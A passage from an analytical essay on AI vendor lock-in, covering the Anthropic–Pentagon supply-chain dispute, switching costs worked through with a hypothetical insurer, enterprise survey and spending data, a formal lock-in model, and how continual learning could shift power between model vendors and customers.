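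The National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could cover ordinary products. A company that can push updates to its software could "manipulate" it, and one that can suspend a customer for not paying could "deny" access. On that reading, control over updates is a legal risk for any vendor that sells to the government, even if the vendor never uses that control.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

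### The copy and its successors

According to the facts both sides accepted, Anthropic had no control over the Claude model the Pentagon was already running, but a good deal of control over the next one. These two kinds of control are easy to confuse because vendors that host their own models usually have both. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for ChatGPT users overnight, but Anthropic could only offer the Pentagon a new Claude model and wait for it to pass the tests.

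The Pentagon benefited from having a copy with frozen weights, because the model it used stayed the same as the one it had tested, and no one at Anthropic could alter it during an operation. Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no back door rests partly on the weights being frozen. A copy that kept learning in the field would have needed repeated testing, even if Anthropic had no access to it.

Freezing the model weakened the Pentagon's position on successors. Its copy of Claude could not learn a new adversary's tactics or improve with practice, so the Pentagon would eventually want a better version, and only Anthropic could train one. The Pentagon's need for successors comes partly from freezing, unlike Cursor's need for access. If its Claude could have learned safely from classified work, the Pentagon could have waited longer for the next version and accepted fewer conditions to get it.

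This control had limited value. The Pentagon could keep the old version for as long as its contract allowed, and it could reject a new version that refused too much. The old Claude could also learn about many new tactics from notes and retrieved documents, without retraining. Anthropic's main power was to decide what to offer, and as with Ash's downloaded model, that power matters more as the old copy becomes outdated.

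Control of successor models could also let a vendor enforce contract terms that it otherwise couldn't. Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon was using Claude for mass surveillance, but if it suspected this, it could decline to supply the next version or train it to refuse such work. Michael objected to a more direct form of control. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A military would understandably dislike that arrangement, but it would have come from the contract and would have been just as awkward with a model that learned.

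### Removing Claude

Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon dropped it as a vendor instead of giving in. This suggests that control over future versions did not give Anthropic strong leverage. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to a news article that Lin describes, so Hegseth had a replacement for at least some purposes.

Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most about $100 million a year to a company whose reported valuation later passed $900 billion. The label was a bigger threat because it could drive away other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

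Few customers could fight back as the government did. It could threaten to compel supply and order its contractors to drop the vendor. If Elm's vendor trained the next version to refuse more claims, Elm could complain or leave, but it couldn't declare the vendor a security risk. So the case is decent evidence that a very powerful customer with other suppliers can resist a vendor, but weak evidence that an insurer like Elm could.

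Much of the civilian government blocked Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management cut off access on the day of Trump's order to stop using it, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But blocking a tool takes much less work than replacing it. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services was telling staff to "understand dependencies" and look for alternatives.

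Trade associations told Lin's court that their members were having to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. After the September ruling, contractors still had to work out whether the ban covered an accounting or personnel system that contained Claude. The National Law Review expected some to remove Anthropic's products entirely, to be safe.

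The Pentagon's defense of the ban suggests that Claude was widely used. Anthropic argued that a narrower measure would have been enough. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" by removing Claude everywhere, because examining every main contractor's uses of Claude would have meant delay, expense and uncertainty.

That removal seems to have taken longer than planned. ETV Bharat described it as still under way in late September, more than three weeks after the 180-day deadline, though the litigation may have slowed it. None of these accounts gives the money or staff time spent, or compares the replacements with Claude on the same work. So we know that the Pentagon was willing to switch, but not how much it lost by doing so.

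Parts of the government also wanted Anthropic's next model, and were evidently less willing to do without it than without the old Claude. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced a program to defend computer systems with its new model, Mythos. Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began using it. The White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it too.

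## How hard is it to change vendors?

The Pentagon dropped Claude because Hegseth ordered it to, but a company usually drops a vendor only when it expects to gain more than it loses by switching. The harder it is to switch, the worse a vendor can treat its existing customers, compared with how a competitor would treat them, before they leave. Office chatbots and coding assistants are now easy to replace. A finished system that a company has tested, connected to its records and trained its staff to use is much harder to replace. Competition protects customers fairly well against high prices, but poorly against practices that all the big vendors share.

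### What a vendor can charge a customer who can't easily leave

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses or spends when it moves to another vendor. Before Elm, the hypothetical insurer, signs a contract, several vendors compete for its business. A year later it has written prompts, built tests and trained people around one model, and much of that work would be worth less with another. Its vendor can now raise the price or worsen the terms, up to the point where Elm would rather start again elsewhere. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

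In a 1978 article, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described how one party to a contract can exploit the other's investment. In their example, a publisher hires a press from the printer who owns it. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a lower price, down to the point where the printer would do better with another client. In 1987 Paul Klemperer showed that sellers who expect customers to find it hard to switch may compete for new ones with low prices and charge them more later, so a cheap first contract may cost more in the end.

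Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a rival would charge Elm $2 million a year for an equally good model, and moving to it would cost $600,000 once. Elm looks three years ahead and ignores interest:

highest extra charge = $600,000 ÷ 3 = $200,000 a year

Elm's vendor can therefore charge about 10% more than the rival before Elm would save money by switching. If it charged $250,000 a year more, Elm would overpay by $750,000 over three years and could save $150,000 by leaving, after the cost of switching.

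The result depends on how far ahead Elm looks. If Elm expects the rival's offer to stay competitive for only one year, it has one year to recover its $600,000, and the vendor can charge 30% more. Frequent changes in which vendor is best can therefore discourage a customer from switching, because the vendor it just left may be the best one next year.

A vendor can use this power without raising its price. Inc. Russia, citing the payments company Ramp, reports that the average price of processing a million tokens fell 21% in October 2026. If rivals cut their prices by that much and Elm's vendor cuts by 15%, Elm pays $1.7 million where a rival would charge $1.58 million. The $120,000 difference is too small to justify moving, and Elm may not notice it because its bill has gone down.

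### Signs that customers can leave

Vendors' market shares have changed a lot in a short time. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications and estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it had an interest in that result. Its previous annual report, which Willison (2024) quotes, described some businesses moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became the best available.

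Only 11% of the builders in Menlo's 2025 survey had changed vendors in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had not changed models at all. Market growth explains how vendors' shares can shift so much when so few customers leave. By Menlo's estimate, spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. If a market grows in the same proportion, from 100 units to 240, a vendor whose sales rise from 50 units to 60 drops from a 50% share to 25% without losing any customers. Changes in market share are therefore good evidence that vendors have to compete for new work, but much weaker evidence that customers can move existing work to another vendor.

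Customers who stay with a vendor may be happy with it rather than stuck. Menlo itself calls changing vendors relatively easy but increasingly rare. Customers do change models quickly when they want to. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users were on the new Sonnet, and the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%.

Payment records are more reliable than survey answers about what companies buy. Ramp follows spending by more than 85,000 American firms. In September 2026, 43.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 55.9% paid for AI of any kind, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. These figures put a minimum on the share that paid both:

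43.8% + 40.6% − 55.9% = 28.5%

At least half of the firms that paid for AI therefore paid both companies. The overlap has grown quickly. In an earlier piece, *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, put it at 16% of all firms, up from 8% a year before.

A firm that already pays two vendors has an account, a contract and probably a security approval with each, which removes some of the work of switching. But Kharazian suggests that firms may have two vendors because engineers prefer one model and the sales team uses another, or because they are trying out a second vendor before settling on one. Neither explanation implies that the second model could immediately take over the first one's job. If Elm's lawyers use ChatGPT while Claude decides its claims, Elm still has no tested replacement for its claims system.

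Ramp thinks AI vendors have little hold over their customers. Its *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another generative AI vendor, and argues that changing models is far easier than replacing a company's sales-records or payroll software. It names Google and Microsoft, which bundle AI with office software that firms already use, as exceptions. Kharazian, writing about coding tools, calls the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models minimal, and Dwarkesh Patel has claimed that switching now costs nothing.

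The 43% is hard to compare with Menlo's 11%. Ramp counted customers who had come to Anthropic from elsewhere, and its figure has no one-year limit, whereas Menlo asked builders of AI applications about the past year. Ramp's data also include ordinary subscriptions, which an employee can replace in an afternoon. As Inc. Russia points out, Ramp's customers are more likely than other businesses to use digital financial tools, so they may also be quicker to try a new vendor.

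Large companies seem to add a second AI vendor well before they move much of their spending away from the first. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* found that 44% of the large companies it surveyed used Anthropic in live products, but that OpenAI still received about 56% of their spending on models. The 100 chief information officers surveyed by the investment firm expected OpenAI's share to fall only to 53% in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

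Model marketplaces come closest to showing whether customers switch when the technical obstacles are small. On OpenRouter, a developer can reach many vendors' models through one connection. The economist Andrey Fradkin studied its usage data in 2025 and found that new models gained users rapidly and levelled off within weeks, and that many applications used several models at once. Some releases took use from competing models, while others mostly attracted new use. This is strong evidence that customers will switch when switching is easy. But marketplace users have already set up their software to change models, which is much of the work Elm would still have to do.

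### What a customer has to leave behind

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Vendors hide most of this reasoning, but a model does better on a long task if it has access to its earlier reasoning. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* describes OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compressed the record when it grew too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

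OpenAI encrypts these records, so the customer can store them and send them back but can't read them or give them to another vendor's model. Anthropic and Google encrypt theirs too. A customer who changes vendors in the middle of a task can pass on the conclusions and documents in plain text, but the new model has to reconstruct the reasoning behind them.

Losing the hidden reasoning affects only work in progress. Suppose Elm's model is three days into investigating a suspicious warehouse fire. Elm could let it finish and give the next investigation to a new vendor's model. Nothing would be lost, because every investigation starts without any hidden reasoning. Switching is even easier for a system that decides each claim in a single step. The problem becomes serious when the old vendor shuts the model down or cuts Elm off before the work is finished. Even then, Elm would not give up the whole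 gain of 25 points, since another vendor may offer a similar feature.

A customer loses more by changing vendors if the old vendor stores what the AI remembers between tasks. The customer may find it hard to search this memory, correct it, or extract the facts it needs. For example, if Elm's vendor stores the lesson that a certain builder's estimates already include tax, Elm might have to learn it again after changing vendors. Elm avoids this by saving the same note in its own files.

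Vendors also train their models to work with particular tools, such as their own environments for running code or browsing the web, and the models often perform worse with generic ones. A customer that has built on those tools may need to redesign part of its software when it leaves. Mozilla.ai, which published the analysis, is building an open-source product to help developers avoid such dependence, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. The analysis's technical description is plausible, but it does not estimate the cost of leaving.

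Most of the cost of changing vendors is probably people's time. Verint had to do a great deal of testing before it could replace Claude 3 Haiku. Switching can be expensive even when the computing bill is low. Xu and colleagues cite a study of software for choosing headlines in which one round of fine-tuning used about $3 of computer time, but the researchers rated the effort of putting the method into practice as high.

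### Where the 71% comes from

IBM's press release *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (17 June 2026) reports that 71% of executives said it would be difficult to switch their primary AI vendor or model. It describes most of their organizations as locked into systems they cannot easily change.

The number comes from *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, a report by the IBM Institute for Business Value. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives across 16 geographies and 17 industries between February and April 2026. The sample leans toward large, complex companies. IBM presents the result as a choice between two answers, with 29% calling a switch easy, so a company facing three weeks of tests is in the same group as one that would have to rebuild everything.

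Other answers in the survey are more informative:

- Among executives whose companies had switched vendors or tried to in the past two years, 75% found it difficult. They blamed moving data, revalidating models, compliance rules and technical lock-in.
- 57% said that replacing a core model would mean untangling it from other systems to a significant degree, or a complete rebuild.
- 56% said that moving their core AI systems and applications to another vendor would take at least six months.

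IBM sells products to people who are worried by figures like these. The report promotes a "sovereignty software platform" that IBM offers with the chip company AMD, and recommends mainframe computers, one of IBM's oldest products. Two of its authors work for IBM's consulting arm. IBM also publishes its own open models, Granite, and charges for hosting them. This doesn't make the answers false, but IBM chose questions whose answers would help it sell these products.

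The survey and the payment data are compatible because they measure different things. Ramp's data mostly show which vendors a firm pays, while IBM asked about "core" systems, including their data, rules and connections. A bank can add a second chatbot this week and still need six months to move its fraud checks. The 75% figure deserves more attention than the 71% because those executives had some experience of switching, though companies may be more likely to remember a move as a switch if it was painful.

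IBM's survey also gives reason to doubt that companies with several vendors can easily switch between them. About 45% of the executives mainly used two or three AI vendors, and 28% used four or more. But when IBM analyzed why companies had several, it ranked deliberate risk reduction last and internal fragmentation first, with different departments having bought different things.

In the same survey, 72% of the executives said they would accept 20% higher costs to keep several vendors if it gave them more strategic freedom. For Elm, that would be $400,000 a year, twice the $200,000 its vendor could overcharge in the example, so keeping several vendors would be a poor way to guard against high prices alone. It might make sense for a company that fears an outage or a sudden loss of access. 81% of the executives said that seven days without their main vendor would have a severe or critical effect.

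### How staff learning can tie a customer to a frozen model

Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a customer's own experience can keep it with one vendor. In it, an incumbent vendor sells an AI model, a customer adapts that model into a product for its own users, and a rival vendor later arrives with an alternative.

In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or a low fee, and also how open to be. Openness, written η, covers anything that helps a customer adapt the model, from good documentation to downloadable weights. The customer then decides how much adaptation work, Q, to do. More work makes the product better, so people use it more, but the work costs money:

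cost in period 1 = cQ₁² ÷ (1 + η₁)

Here c sets the general cost of adaptation. The customer earns θ for each unit of use and pays the vendor a fee of w, so the most profitable amount of work is:

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) ÷ 2c

A lower fee or greater openness therefore leads the customer to do more work. Through that work, its staff also learn which instructions the model follows, where it makes mistakes and how to test for them. This experience makes further work on the same family of models easier, and k measures the strength of this effect.

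In the second period, the customer can stay or move to the rival. Both vendors end up charging the low fee and being as open as possible, so only what happened in the first period separates them. Experience has divided the cost of staying by 1 + kQ₁. But the incumbent's openness has divided the cost of leaving by 1 + η₁, because published tools and know-how for one model often help with another. The customer stays if:

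kQ₁ ≥ η₁

This leaves the incumbent with three strategies worth considering, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table shows the results of their formulas for the values in one of their illustrations, where θ = 5, c = 1, fees are 2.5 or 0.5, and openness is between 0 and 1.5.

| Strength of staff learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | First openness | Adaptation work (Q₁) | Model used later |
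|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Rival's |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Incumbent's |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Incumbent's |

When staff learn little that is specific to the incumbent's model, keeping the customer would cost the incumbent too much. It therefore harvests. It charges the high fee, opens its model fully so that the customer uses it heavily, and then lets the customer go. When staff learn somewhat more, the incumbent defends by still charging the high fee but publishing much less, which makes the rival's model harder to adopt. When staff learn more still, the incumbent can dominate by charging a low fee. The customer then does so much work on the model that its staff's experience keeps it from switching, even though the incumbent is almost fully open.

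Xu and colleagues hold the quality of both vendors' underlying models fixed, so the lock-in comes from what the customer's staff learn. A vendor could therefore tie customers to a model that it never retrained. A vendor's power over updates is separate from the difficulty of leaving that vendor, even if a customer faces both.

Freezing may still make it harder to change vendors. If a model can't learn Elm's habits, Elm's staff have to learn how the model behaves instead. But an update can make some of that knowledge useless. Customers have less reason to stay with a vendor whose model changes a lot between versions, because their staff would have to relearn a lot whether they stayed or switched.

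Holding quality fixed also removes one of the main reasons customers leave. Menlo found that builders chose models mainly for performance, and a large improvement in a rival's model could outweigh years of experience with the old one. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the models are close enough in ability for price, openness and experience to determine which one customers choose.

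Xu and colleagues also assume a rather short-sighted customer, which chooses its work to maximize profit in the current period and doesn't consider that the experience will make it harder to leave. A careful company might split its work between two vendors or demand a long price guarantee. The incumbent also never charges its loyal customer more than the rival would, because the model restricts the strength of learning to a range where the high fee would drive the customer away in the second period. The vendor therefore gains repeat business but not the 10% extra charge in Elm's example.

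No one has yet measured k. Xu and colleagues suggest an experiment in which some teams get more practice than others with one vendor's model, and then all the teams adapt both that model and a rival's to new tasks. If practice cut the cost of adapting the familiar model by a fifth but didn't change the cost of adapting the rival's, none of the experience would carry over. If both costs fell by a fifth, the teams would have learned general skills and would be no more tied to the first vendor than before.

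### Why compulsory openness can backfire

Xu and colleagues show that a law forcing vendors to be fully open can do harm when the incumbent would otherwise choose Dominate, even though open models are easier for customers to adapt and to leave. Under Dominate, the incumbent charges a low fee at first because the customer will stay and keep paying. If the law makes the rival's model so easy to adopt that the customer will leave anyway, the incumbent has no reason to offer the low fee, so it harvests instead.

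In the illustration with k = 0.26, requiring openness raises the first fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer does 42% less adaptation work in the first period, even though the model is easier to adapt. In the second period, when the customer can easily adopt the rival's model, it does slightly more. The total benefit to vendors, the customer and its users falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this kind of loss the openness trap.

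The trap is narrow in this example. The formulas give a loss only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range the theory covers. At k = 0.25, the incumbent would also choose Dominate, but compulsory openness would raise the total benefit by about 6%. Compulsory openness always helps when the incumbent would choose Defend, and it changes nothing under Harvest, where the vendor is already fully open. The trap can also disappear if staff can use enough of their experience with the rival's model.

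This is a reason to look at how vendors would change their prices before passing such a law, but not a general argument against openness. Full openness, as the theory defines it, also goes beyond what most disclosure rules require. Documents that a vendor gives only to a regulator might do little to help a competitor, so they wouldn't necessarily cause the same price change.

### When competition protects the customer

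Competition removes most of a vendor's leverage over price when a rival is about as good and the customer can test that rival on its own work. Elm is in a strong position if it keeps its rulebook, notes and old claims in its own files and decides each claim in a single step. Public price lists also help, because a vendor can't easily raise the price for customers who are stuck without also raising it for those it is trying to attract. Large buyers can get better terms by negotiating. People who have signed or seen contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic told Ramp's economist that the customer has more bargaining power, and about 1% of the firms in Ramp's data account for 80% of spending on the two vendors. Elm couldn't count on the same treatment with an ordinary account.

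The protection weakens when one vendor is clearly ahead. If its model saves Elm $300,000 a year more than any rival's, the vendor can charge that amount on top of the $200,000 it gains from the cost of moving. Elm is then partly paying for a better product, which is not hold-up. But Elm has fewer ways to resist bad terms, and losing access would hurt it more. Elm can also remain dependent on a cloud company after changing models if its data and tools stay with that company.

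Competition helps least when the vendors all do the same thing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each encrypt their models' reasoning, so switching among them doesn't give Elm reasoning records it can read or take elsewhere. They also retire models on similar schedules. Elm can choose a vendor with a longer notice period, but it will soon have to replace any closed model it rents.

Retiring a model does weaken the vendor's leverage over price. Suppose that upgrading to the same vendor's next model would cost Elm $400,000 in testing and changes, while moving to a rival would still cost $600,000. Elm can't keep its current model, so switching vendors costs only $200,000 more than staying. Over three years, that lets the vendor charge about $67,000 a year extra, or 3%, compared with 10% before. But Elm has to spend at least $400,000 whichever vendor it chooses, and it will face a similar bill when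 the next model retires.

When a company with a system like Verint's is forced to replace a model, it has to run the tests anyway, and it can include a rival's models for much less than a separate search would cost. A forced replacement should therefore be a good time to change vendors, but few of the projects in Kim's study did so when they had to change models.

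## Would models that learn on the job weaken or strengthen vendors?

Elm's vendor can charge about 10% more than a rival because moving would cost Elm $600,000, mostly for testing and software changes. If Elm's model had spent two years learning from its claims, leaving would also mean giving up whatever the model had learned. Elm would probably depend on its vendor more than it does today, while an insurer like Ash, which runs its own copy, would depend on its supplier less.

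### Patel's case that vendors would gain

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel makes the fullest case that vendors would gain. He doesn't think a model that only writes notes to itself can do a whole job as well as a person. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom tries it once and leaves notes for the next. However long the line, the notes won't let the last student play well on the first attempt. Patel expects many workplace skills to be like this.

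Once a model builds up skill in its weights, replacing it is like firing an employee who has months of experience and training a new one. Patel thinks AI companies now lack this hold on their customers, since a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. When he asked Dario Amodei how AI labs would make money, Amodei compared them to cloud providers, which earn high margins even though their services are similar to one another. Patel answers that cloud providers earn those margins because moving between clouds is slow and expensive, and that continual learning would give AI labs the same advantage.

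If leaving costs Elm $1.5 million of learned skill on top of the $600,000:

highest extra charge = ($600,000 + $1,500,000) ÷ 3 = $700,000 a year

That is 35% more than the rival's price of $2 million. If Elm could take all of the model's learning to the rival, the premium would fall back to 10%, and if it could take half, to about 23%.

The $1.5 million loss depends on how fast a replacement model learns. If the skill is worth $250,000 a month and the new model acquires it steadily over a year, Elm loses half of that year's value, or $1.5 million. But if Elm has kept its old claims and the new model can learn from them in two months, the loss is only $250,000 and the highest extra charge falls to about 14%. Patel's comparison with an employee may overstate the lock-in, because a model that learned well from experience might absorb ten years of files in a few weeks, which a new adjuster can't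 do.

Patel also expects continual learning to help whichever vendor is ahead. The best model attracts the most users and the hardest work, and feedback from those users improves it further. This would push vendors to release models sooner. Anthropic began using Mythos internally in February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from use, a competitor's weaker model could spend those four months learning from customers.

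The lock-in and the leader's advantage partly conflict. If Elm's lessons stay in a private set of weights, they tie Elm to its vendor but don't help the vendor's other customers. If the vendor adds them to its shared model, it pulls ahead of other vendors, but Elm's competitors get some of the benefit. Patel acknowledges that combining many customers' weights may be harder than updating one customer's, though he expects researchers to solve the problem.

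A vendor would also need permission to learn from business customers. Patel expects it to offer discounts to those who agree and perhaps to withhold its best model from those who refuse. OpenAI's half-price fine-tuning for customers who shared their data was an early version of the discount. He thinks customers will see the risk but may accept it because otherwise their model would never improve at their work.

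### Why separate weights favor large customers

To generate text, a machine has to fetch the model's weights from memory. It can then apply them to many customers' requests at once, so those customers share the cost of fetching them. A customer with its own weights has to pay the full cost.

Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3, which uses only some of its weights for each token, runs efficiently when it is generating more than 2,400 sequences at once. Some round numbers show how a figure of that size can arise. Suppose a chip can do the calculation for 300 weights in the time it takes to fetch one, and each token uses one-eighth of the model's N weights. For a large batch of B sequences, the machine has to fetch all N weights, because different sequences use different parts of the model. It does B × N ÷ 8 calculations. Fetching and calculating take equally long when:

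N = (B × N ÷ 8) ÷ 300

B = 300 × 8 = 2,400

With a smaller batch, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory. For a lone user, the machine fetches N ÷ 8 weights per token. In a full batch, it fetches N weights for 2,400 tokens, or N ÷ 2,400 per token. The lone user therefore needs 300 times as much machine time per token, consistent with Patel's estimate that the penalty is 100 times or more.

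An insurer would need much less machine time per token than a lone user. If Elm ran 1,000 claims at the same time, it would need only 2.4 times as much per token as a full batch. It could save up routine claims and run them together at night, but it couldn't make a customer on the phone wait.

Patel's estimate applies only if learning requires changing the full set of weights. If the lessons fit into LoRA adapters, customers can share one base model and most of the penalty disappears. This advantage for large customers therefore depends on whether adapters are enough, which researchers haven't settled.

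### Learning from customers without storing their data

A vendor that learned from Elm's claims might use the knowledge to compete with Elm. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) describes how an AI company could draw know-how from a customer's prompts, files and answers, and then sell a product in that customer's market. Dinneen and Vagle consider software, law and finance especially exposed, because the text employees there give a model can reveal much of what their company sells.

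To learn from customers with frozen models, the vendor would have to store much of their text and train on it later. A model that learned during each session could learn from the text right away, and the vendor could then delete it. The vendor might then satisfy a narrow version of zero data retention, a contract term under which it keeps no record of inputs and outputs, and still have Elm's know-how in the model's weights.

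With current methods, a vendor that discarded every session immediately would probably get a model that learned more slowly. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that updates a model's weights while customers use it through an ordinary chat connection. The service stores past sessions to train on them repeatedly, and they found this storage critical for learning efficiently from limited experience.

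OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business customers' inputs and outputs without permission. Dinneen and Vagle think these promises probably also cover continual learning, but they see gaps. A vendor might claim that the promise doesn't cover summaries of a customer's work that the customer never sees, or that using customers' data to write tests or improve hidden instructions isn't training. Customers would struggle to detect a violation because only the vendor knows what went into the model. Dinneen and Vagle advise customers to list what the vendor may do with their information and forbid everything else.

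A customer without such a contract has few good legal options in the United States. To win a trade secret case, Elm would have to identify a specific secret, but its know-how is spread across thousands of ordinary decisions. Antitrust law mainly protects competition, so a vendor could probably demand data in return for access. If it then began selling insurance, it would add a competitor to the market. Dinneen and Vagle suggest a rule like the one for phone companies, which may not use what they learn from carrying customers' calls for their own marketing without consent.

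They concede that nobody outside the labs knows whether any of this is happening. Customers can also protect themselves with open models or private clouds, and competition may leave vendors too weak to demand data. They add that some of the knowledge a vendor would need may be tacit and impossible to reconstruct from what customers type.

That last limit is weaker for models that learn on the job. Elm's adjusters can't explain how they recognize an old leak, so a vendor reading their prompts wouldn't learn how they do it. But a model given thousands of photographs along with the adjusters' final decisions might learn to recognize old leaks too.

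### Would customers insist on holding the weights?

Will Brown of Prime Intellect expects continual learning to weaken vendors. He argues that firms needing zero data retention will require weights they hold themselves. If Elm's model has learned from claimants' medical reports, its weights may contain private information about the claimants. A vendor that keeps those weights still has something derived from the reports, even if it has deleted every document.

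Herbie Bradley, who writes about AI and the economy, replied that customers have accepted hosted fine-tuning for years. This shows that many companies will let a vendor hold weights trained on their data. But a company that fine-tunes a model chooses which examples to upload and can remove names first. A model that learned from everything its users did would be harder to approve, so Brown may be right about banks and hospitals even if Bradley is right about most other customers.

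A vendor could also let Elm store a learned adapter in Elm's own cloud account and load it only while the model is running. Elm would then hold everything the model had learned about its claims. But the adapter would work only with that vendor's base model, so this wouldn't make it much easier for Elm to switch vendors. Brown's customers need the base weights too, or at least a base model that several companies are willing to run.

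According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), the startup is developing a separate model that runs on the customer's systems, learns how the organization works, and improves prompts before they reach a large model from any vendor. If this worked, Elm could change vendors and keep the learner. The only evidence so far is the company's own claims. The large model would still receive the lessons as a prompt, so the approach would be least useful for the skills in Patel's saxophone example.

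### Bradley's case for large firms

Bradley disagreed with Brown about hosting, but he also expects power to move away from vendors. He thinks AI companies are short of useful data, and that the most valuable data left is inside large firms, in their procedures, work records and financial models. AI companies pay former bankers to recreate this kind of material, but the copies lag behind what working bankers know. Large firms therefore have good reason to keep their knowledge to themselves and use it to train their own agents.

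Bradley also describes how many separately trained models could share what they learn. A vendor, or a company with many departments, would repeat four steps:

1. Give each user or department a copy of the same weights, w.
2. Let each copy learn from its own work, which changes its weights by a different amount, Δ.
3. Average the copies.
4. Hand out the average as the new starting point.

With n copies:

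w(new) = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + ... + Δₙ) ÷ n

If a weight starts at 1.00 and two copies change it to 1.30 and 0.90, the merged value is 1.10. Bradley says such merging often preserves a large fraction of what the separate models can do, though he gives no figures. A simple average keeps changes that many copies share but dilutes those that only one has made. If Elm's copy were one of a thousand and no other copy had learned the same thing, the merged model would keep only a thousandth of Elm's change. Averaging would suit general skills better than rules specific to one insurer.

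Bradley thinks security and privacy concerns will prevent different firms from merging their models, but each firm can still merge its own departments' models. A bank with 50 departments would have much more to combine than a small insurer. He also imagines firms selling trained models to each other, or buying a smaller company mainly for what its agents have learned, but he calls these ideas speculative.

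He sees another obstacle to vendor lock-in. Many firms get better results by using several vendors' models together. They can give the same text notes to every model, but they would have to pay to train each vendor's weights separately. This might lead firms to keep using notes even after learning in the weights became possible.

His argument works best for knowledge that only one firm has. If Elm refuses to share its claims but Ash sells similar ones to the same vendor, the vendor can still learn most of what it needs about burst pipes. Each insurer might prefer that nobody shared, but a discount would still tempt them. Large firms with unusual data could gain power over vendors while other firms gain none.

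### Did firms avoid Claude Fable 5 over data retention?

Bradley claims that most companies avoided Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its data policy, and cites this as evidence that companies will give up a better model to protect their data. When the model came out on 9 June 2026, Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even when customers used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so zero data retention was not available. Anthropic's reason was that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and it couldn't detect the pattern if it deleted each session immediately.

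The policy put some firms off. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new rules. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) says that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the policy difficult.

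Spending data suggest that price mattered too. In August, Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reported that Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost half as much, accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp concluded that Fable's extra performance wasn't worth the price to most businesses. Ramp's sample leans toward technology firms, so regulated companies' objections to data retention probably explain less of Fable's low use in this sample than they would among banks. By late August, Fable's share of spending on Anthropic had stalled at 11%, according to Fortune (2026).

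Fable 5's release was also interrupted when Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June, three days after launch, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*. None of these figures shows how many companies rejected the model or why. Bradley is right that retention kept some important customers away, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main reason most businesses stayed with other models. He also mentions cost as a reason to stay with an older model.

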